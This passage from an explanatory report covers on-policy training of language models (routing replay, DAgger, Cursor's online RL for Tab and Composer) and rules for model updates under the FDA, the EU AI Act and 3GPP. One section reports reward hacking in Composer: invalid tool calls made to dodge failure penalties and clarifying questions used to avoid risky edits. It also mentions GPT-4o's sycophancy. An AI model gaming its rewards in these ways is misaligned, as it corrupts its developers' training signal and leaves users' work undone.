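| Fine-tuned model, eight updates | 48.8 | 120 | 68.1 | – |

After step 60 in the first of these runs without replay, the two kinds of software gave at least a tenth of the tokens probabilities that differed by more than a factor of two. With replay, fewer than one token in 10,000 differed by that much. Replay slowed training by about 3 per cent. When Ma and colleagues trained an agent to repair software, replay prevented a collapse and raised the agent's success rate from 31.8 to 38.6 per cent.

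Replay has a drawback in principle, because it trains the model with experts that its current weights might not choose. Zheng and colleagues examined this trade-off in experiments that used hundreds of thousands of processor-hours. When every update used fresh answers, basic training with importance ratios was the most stable method. When they made several updates from one batch, they needed both clipping and replay to keep training stable.

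Developers use these techniques to train commercial models. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token. Cursor combines in-flight updates with routing replay, mainly to keep the training data as close to on-policy as possible during long programming tasks.

### Letting the learner make its own mistakes

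Fresh data also let a model practise getting out of the situations its own mistakes lead to. Robotics researchers worked out why this matters before anyone trained large language models on their own output. In *imitation learning*, a learner copies a teacher's actions, and if it studies only the teacher's runs, it never gets this practice.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how a learner's mistakes can compound. Suppose the learner errs with probability ε in situations the teacher encounters, and the task has T steps. In the worst case, its first mistake leads to an unfamiliar situation and every later action is wrong too. The first mistake could come at any step, with about T/2 steps left on average, so for small ε the expected number of mistakes is about T²ε/2, and the general upper limit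 is T²ε. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent over 100 steps, a learner that always recovered at once would make 0.1 mistakes on average, while the upper limit is 10.

Their method, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), switches control between teacher and learner. At each step of a round, the teacher acts with probability β, and the learner acts otherwise. The teacher labels every situation with the action it would take, even when the learner is in control. The developer adds these labelled situations to those from earlier rounds and trains a new learner on all of them. Usually β is 1 in the first round and then falls towards zero. The simplest version, in which the teacher is in control only in the first round, often worked best.

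With enough rounds, DAgger produces a learner whose mistakes grow in proportion to the length of the task, T, instead of T², as long as the teacher could recover from a mistake within a few steps. If one mistake ruins the rest of the task, the guarantee may be no better than for plain imitation. Ross and colleagues tested the method on two video games, where a crash is harmless. A Simplex monitor switches to the safe controller before the learned one reaches a dangerous state, but DAgger needs the learner to reach such states so that the teacher can show how to recover. On a real road, DAgger would need a safe controller as well.

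### Training on programmers' reactions

Composer is not the only model that Cursor trains on live use. Another is Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it and 0 if Tab shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

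0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so training favours showing it only when p is above 25 per cent.

This training method involves frequent releases. Once Cursor updates Tab, reactions to the previous version are off-policy, and Cursor can collect on-policy reactions only by giving users the new version. At the time of the 2025 post, Cursor needed one and a half to two hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step.

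The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. For the same amount of work, the number of accepted suggestions would have stayed almost the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The acceptance rate therefore rose mainly because the model left out suggestions that users would have rejected.

According to Daily Dose of DS, Cursor described Composer's five-hour cycle in March 2026. The cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' sessions. The evaluations before each release include CursorBench, which Cursor builds from its own engineers' work. CursorBench tasks are larger and vaguer than those in public tests. The median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench, and the median request is only 390 characters long. Cursor also scores the quality of the code and how the agent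 interacts with the user.

In an A/B test with Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, follow-ups expressing dissatisfaction fell by 3.13 per cent and response times fell by 10.3 per cent. Jackson and colleagues do not report the underlying rates or the number of users, so it is hard to tell how noticeable the gains in quality were.

### Rewards that the model learned to exploit

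A model can raise its score without doing better work, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Cursor found two cases in Composer's live training. In the first, Cursor's software discarded examples in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts never received a bad score.

Suppose success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns −1. A task with a 30 per cent chance of success would then earn −0.4 on average. Training would make real attempts at such tasks less likely, while broken calls were not penalised. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

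In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a clarifying question instead. This was harder to recognise than the first case because clarifying questions are often useful. The share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also easier to discover. A model that games a simulated test just gets a higher score, but real users complain when the work doesn't get done. This argument works well for faults that users notice quickly, like an agent that stops editing. It is weaker for faults that users like or can't see. Many ChatGPT users liked the sycophantic GPT-4o of April 2025, and a programmer may keep code for months before anyone finds a security hole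 in it.

Simulated training has similar problems. While training Composer 2, Cursor saw the model start to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, or to use no tool except the terminal. Cursor added rewards to correct these habits. In a simulation, however, engineers can correct them before any customer uses the model.

### Fresh data or more time for checks

Releasing a version every few hours keeps the data almost fully on-policy. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer's rewards are noisy even with such data, and that stale data would make training more likely to push a behaviour too far. Frequent releases also keep each change small, let Cursor correct a fault the same day and give it a recent version to return to.

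But a five-hour cycle leaves little time for testing. OpenAI recognised GPT-4o's sycophancy about two days after the full rollout, and Cursor could release nine more versions in that time. Some important qualities are also hard to test automatically. When Cursor announced Composer 2.5 in May 2026, it said that existing benchmarks do not capture well the model's communication style or how much effort it puts into a task.

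Small losses can also add up unnoticed. Suppose each version scores 0.2 points lower than the last on some test, and Cursor ignores differences of less than a point because they could be chance. Every version would pass, but after a week, or about 34 releases, the score would be almost seven points lower. To catch this, a developer should compare each candidate with a fixed version from weeks earlier as well as with the previous one.

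The experiments on staleness suggest that developers may be able to check each release carefully without losing much by using older data. AReaL lost little performance when its data were up to eight steps old. If the same were true of Composer, eight five-hour steps would allow 40 hours of testing before each release. This is far from certain, because AReaL trained on mathematics problems with clear answers, while Composer trains on users' reactions, which are much noisier. Cursor could find out by training two copies of Composer, one on fresh reactions and one on reactions from the previous day.

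A developer could also keep the newest version in a canary release while everyone else uses one that has passed longer tests. Even 5 per cent of Tab's requests would supply 20 million fresh examples a day. Composer produces fewer but longer interactions, so it might need a larger share.

Releasing every five hours may become less useful as agents take on longer tasks. Most users now react within an hour after Composer suggests an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect people to leave future agents working in the background for hours. By the time a user judges the result, Cursor may already have replaced the version that did the work.

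## Rules for model changes in medical devices, EU law and mobile networks

Cursor can release new weights every five hours because nobody outside the company has to approve them. But a company that retrains a diagnostic model may need a government agency's permission before doctors can use the new version. The European Union (EU) will soon apply related rules to AI in hiring, education and other sensitive areas. In mobile networks, radio conditions can change from one street to the next, so engineers want software to switch models without waiting for approval.

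### Planning changes to a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,247 AI-enabled medical devices by mid-2025, up from fewer than 100 in 2018, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. A significant change to a device can require a new application. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* argues that patients would wait longer for improvements if every retrained model needed one.

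The FDA therefore lets a maker submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the maker can later make the planned changes without applying again. The agency proposed a framework for such changes in 2019 and issued guidance on December 4, 2024. It published the current version on August 18, 2025, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). That version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), describes a plan with three parts.

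The FDA authorised Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, together with a plan for changes to its model. The model is locked, meaning that its weights stay fixed while doctors use it, so every update replaces the model. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update that the maker carried out under that plan.

The first part, the *description of modifications*, lists what may change. A plan for a device like Fibresolve might allow retraining on scans from more hospitals, but not diagnosis of a different disease. A plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning, new medical uses or unrestricted model replacement, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*.

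The second part, the *modification protocol*, sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model and test the result, with pass marks fixed in advance. Fibresolve's new version had to meet the original device's targets for sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it detects) and specificity (the share of disease-free patients it clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The maker also had to show that the new version was *non-inferior* to the old one in subgroups of patients, which normally means no worse by more than a set margin.

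The third part, the *impact assessment*, weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* names only the first two parts, under older titles, as the core of Fibresolve's plan. An impact assessment for a similar device might note that a more sensitive version would find more cases but also send more healthy people for unnecessary tests.

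Fibresolve's two kinds of test, one against a fixed target and one against the previous version, each catch losses that the other can miss. Suppose the fixed target for sensitivity is 70 per cent and the current version reaches 85. A new version that reached 72 would meet the target but fail the comparison with its predecessor. With the comparison alone, small losses could add up over successive updates, as they could with Cursor's frequent releases, but the fixed target limits the total loss.

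Subgroup tests need many patients. If two versions disagree on 10 per cent of patients with the disease and the margin is five percentage points, the formula for paired comparisons given earlier requires about 320 such patients in each subgroup. With a margin of ten points, 80 are enough, but the test could then pass a version that misses almost one patient in ten whom the old version would have found. For an uncommon disease, the maker may have to choose between accepting a wide margin and collecting data for years.

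### How many devices have a plan

Plans are still fairly rare. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7 per cent. Fifteen of the 28 were radiology devices, and US companies made 17. These figures predate the current guidance, so the share may have risen since.

A plan's quality depends on how strict its tests are and whether the patients in them resemble those who will use the device, and a count of plans measures neither. Of the public summaries for the 168 devices, only 77 gave any information on patients' sex, race or ethnicity, and only 26 covered race or ethnicity. For most of these devices, a doctor who relied on the summary could not tell whether the maker had tested the original version on a varied group of patients, let alone an update.

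### What counts as a substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for *high-risk* systems. These are systems for listed purposes in eight areas, including hiring, education and law enforcement, and AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its *provider*, usually the company that develops it and sells it under its own name, must complete a *conformity assessment* to show that the system meets the requirements, including those for accuracy, data quality and human oversight.

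A later change is a *substantial modification* if it meets two conditions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, which reproduces the Act's definitions:

- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the first conformity assessment.
- The change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

The system then needs a new conformity assessment, even if the same customer keeps using it. If another company makes the change, that company becomes the provider and takes on a provider's duties.

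Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, changes to a system that keeps learning after sale are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. This exemption resembles the FDA's plan. It does not cover a provider that replaces a locked model every few months, but that provider can rely on the definition of a substantial change, which excludes any change foreseen in the first assessment.

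The Act is less clear about unforeseen changes. Under its binding definition, a change counts only if it actually affects compliance. Recital 128, in the Act's explanatory introduction, refers to changes that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. A replacement model that passes all the old tests might not count under the definition, but almost any replacement would count under the recital's wording.

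CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) works through several such cases. CERRE is a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, which both supported or contributed to the paper's series. In one case, a retailer buys a system that ranks job applicants. If the retailer also uses it to choose staff for promotion and adds analysis of video recordings, the change is probably substantial. Retraining on the past year's applications is harder to classify, because accuracy may shift between demographic groups. If the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer version that is significantly more or less accurate, the classification depends, according to CERRE, on whether the first assessment anticipated such an update.

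CERRE's second case shows how an update can comply with the law and still cause harm. A hospital uses one system to estimate each patient's risk before surgery, and other systems use that estimate to suggest anaesthetic doses and set alarms on the ward. The provider of the first system improves its estimates for elderly patients, as its plan allows. If the ward system uses sensitive alarms for patients with a risk above 20 per cent, a patient whose estimate falls from 24 to 17 per cent would get less sensitive alarms, although nobody has changed or retested the ward system. The new estimate may be more accurate, but the ward system's provider chose the 20 per cent threshold to suit the old estimates.

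For hiring and most other listed purposes, the provider does the conformity assessment itself. Some biometric systems need a *notified body*, an independent organisation authorised to assess them, and medical devices follow the procedures in existing product law. The vendor of a hiring system therefore decides whether its own change is substantial and, if so, reassesses the system itself, though public authorities can intervene later.

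artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* calls the definition vague, especially for systems built on general-purpose models. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on it. CERRE suggests that these include lists of changes that do and do not count, as EU guidance on medical software already does.

### The new dates and the incentive to wait

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules for the listed purposes will apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. The rules for AI in regulated products will apply from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned.

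Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A company that sold even one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same design afterwards.

This exemption gives companies a reason to keep an old model. Suppose a vendor starts selling a hiring system in November 2027 and a more accurate model becomes available a year later. Installing it might count as a significant design change, which would subject the system to all the high-risk requirements. The vendor could avoid them by keeping the less accurate model, but may not be able to keep it for long if it rents the model from a company that retires old versions.

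### Updates to general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These rules have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2, 2026, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

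The duties after a change depend on who makes it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a general-purpose model only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, the threshold is 10²⁵, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs. A company above the threshold has to document only its own changes and the new training data. The Commission's guidelines are not legally binding, but it bases its enforcement on them.

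The threshold does not apply to the original developer. Its later work on the same large training run, including fine-tuning after release, never creates a new model, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The developer must instead keep its documentation up to date for the authorities and for companies that build on the model. Under this rule, GPT-4o would probably still count as one model after OpenAI's repeated updates, however much they changed its personality.

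Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed, because a small amount of fine-tuning can alter the model's manner or weaken its safeguards. The rules on high-risk systems partly address this problem, because they depend on a system's purpose. A company that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking CVs becomes the provider of a high-risk system even if it does not change the weights.

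Developers of the most capable models have further duties. The Act presumes that a model poses *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm to health, security or society, if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must evaluate such a model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice sets out how to do this. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code requires developers to carry out a full risk management process before releasing such a model or making any significant update to it.

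The law is less clear on canary releases and A/B tests. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. CERRE points out that high-risk systems have a regulated route for such tests, while general-purpose models seem to have none. If a test on a few users counts as a release, the developer must meet its legal duties before it has the evidence the test would provide.

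### Switching models in a mobile network

3GPP, which writes the technical standards for mobile networks, has studied models that run in phones and base stations. Some predict which radio beam will reach a phone best. Others compress the phone's reports on its radio channel, which a second model in the network then reconstructs. 3GPP's report TR 38.843, part of its Release 18 standards, provides the basic framework.

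*On the Combination of AI and Wireless Technologies* (2024) defines the main terms. *Selection* means choosing one of several models for a task, and *activation* means turning a model on for it. *Switching* means turning off the active model and turning on another. *Fallback* means returning to the conventional, non-AI method. The term is narrower here than in products such as Claude, where a fallback leads to another language model. The conventional method has a role similar to the safe controller's in the Simplex architecture.

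*An Overview of the 3GPP Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes two approaches 3GPP studied for deciding who may order a switch. In the first, the network manages an AI function on the phone and orders any switch or fallback. In the second, each model has an identifier, and either the network or the phone may give the order.

Performance monitoring, such as comparing a phone's beam predictions with later measurements, triggers model changes. *AI/ML Life Cycle Management for Interoperable AI Native RAN* (2025) proposes a controller that responds when short-term performance falls below a set level. The controller can keep the current model, turn the AI function off, switch to another available model or temporarily fall back to the conventional method. A slower management system handles retraining and the delivery of new models.

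Later releases turned parts of this framework into standards. According to *Toward a Layer-2 Trigger for AI/ML Lifecycle Management in 6G* (Kumar, 2026), Release 19 covers selection, activation, switching, fallback and monitoring for models that work on one side of the connection. Release 20 extends the work to pairs of models, such as one that compresses a report and another that reconstructs it, and includes a procedure for matching them.

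According to Kumar, these releases set no deadline for a corrective switch to take effect. To see how much this matters, Kumar simulated a network cell in which conditions changed just as a new controller took over, running each of 150 new controllers of varying quality 20 times. One method returned control to the old controller when performance fell below a threshold. Another blended the two controllers' commands and reduced the new one's share when the system seemed to be losing stability. The table shows the total shortfall in service (lower is better).

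| Extra delay before a correction (steps) | No correction | Rollback at a threshold | Blending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.0 | 20.5 | 7.6 |
| 5 | 47.0 | 46.3 | 35.0 |
| 10 | 47.0 | – | 41.3 |
| 40 | 47.0 | – | 44.4 |

In the simulation, a delay of five steps removed almost all the benefit of rollback and most of the benefit of blending. This supports having a deadline, but it does not show how long the deadline should be, because the simulation was simple and its steps do not correspond to any number of milliseconds.

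Kumar suggests preparing the alternative models in advance, so that a very short command can select one. Phones already change cells in a similar way. But the command would travel through a network layer that lacks the usual protection against tampering. An attacker could forge a command that switches the phone to a poor model. A forged command to fall back would do less harm, because the phone would only lose the AI function. An attacker could also block a genuine command, which would leave a failing model in use. Kumar therefore wants each device to be able to fall back on its own if it loses contact.

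With paired models, if the phone switches and the network does not, the network may try to reconstruct a report compressed by a model that does not match its own. Release 20 does not specify how the two sides should switch together or recover from a mismatch.

### Who approves a change, and on what evidence

The table compares the rules. In the EU rows, it covers changes that count as substantial or significant.

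| Rules | Who approves | When | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA plan | The FDA approves the plan, and the maker approves each version | Before release | Tests and pass marks fixed in the plan |
| EU, hiring systems | The provider | Before release | The provider's own conformity assessment |
| EU, medical devices | Often a notified body | Before release | A conformity assessment under product law |
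| EU, models with systemic risk | The developer | Before release | The developer's evaluations and risk assessment |
| 3GPP | The network or the phone | After performance falls | Live measurements |

Under an FDA plan, the maker judges its own results, but the FDA has already approved the tests. The maker therefore cannot choose its tests after seeing which ones the new version passes. OpenAI had more freedom when it released the April 2025 GPT-4o update despite its experts' unease.

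The 3GPP approach uses the most recent evidence because it measures how the model performs in current conditions. It works only where some failure is tolerable, because performance has to fall before the system switches models. A few badly chosen radio beams may slow a download, whereas a missed diagnosis can delay treatment for months. Doctors may also take months to learn that a diagnosis was wrong, so live measurements would trigger a switch too late.

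### Can a plan cover a general-purpose model?

Pre-approved plans seem to suit narrow models better than general ones. Fibresolve is used to answer one medical question, and doctors can eventually establish the right answer, so its maker can list the permitted changes and test most of what matters. A new version of a general-purpose model may differ from the old one in thousands of ways, many of which nobody thought to list. CERRE adds that general-purpose systems usually have no first conformity assessment to compare a change with. If such a system can also use tools and plan its own work, it may start doing high-risk tasks that nobody assigned.

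One option is to approve the use instead of the model. The vendor of a hiring system could commit to testing every new underlying model on the same set of past applications, and set a minimum accuracy and a maximum difference in error rates between men and women. Changes in abilities that the hiring system doesn't use would not matter. The vendor could include this test in its first conformity assessment, so that a replacement that passed would be a foreseen change. The test would also be ready if the developer retired the current model, perhaps with only 60 days' notice.

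This works well when the product gives a limited kind of output, such as a score or a ranked list. It works less well if recruiters can also ask open questions about a candidate, and it hardly works for a general chatbot, because nobody can list all its uses. For a chatbot, a plan could fix the procedure instead: which tests to run, how many users to include in a canary release and which measurements would trigger a rollback. The EU's code of practice already moves toward this by requiring a risk management process before significant updates.

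OpenAI's release process in early 2025 had no test for sycophancy, so it would have let the sycophantic GPT-4o through even if a regulator had approved the process. A plan for a general-purpose model therefore needs an expiry date or regular reviews, so that the regulator can add tests for newly discovered faults.
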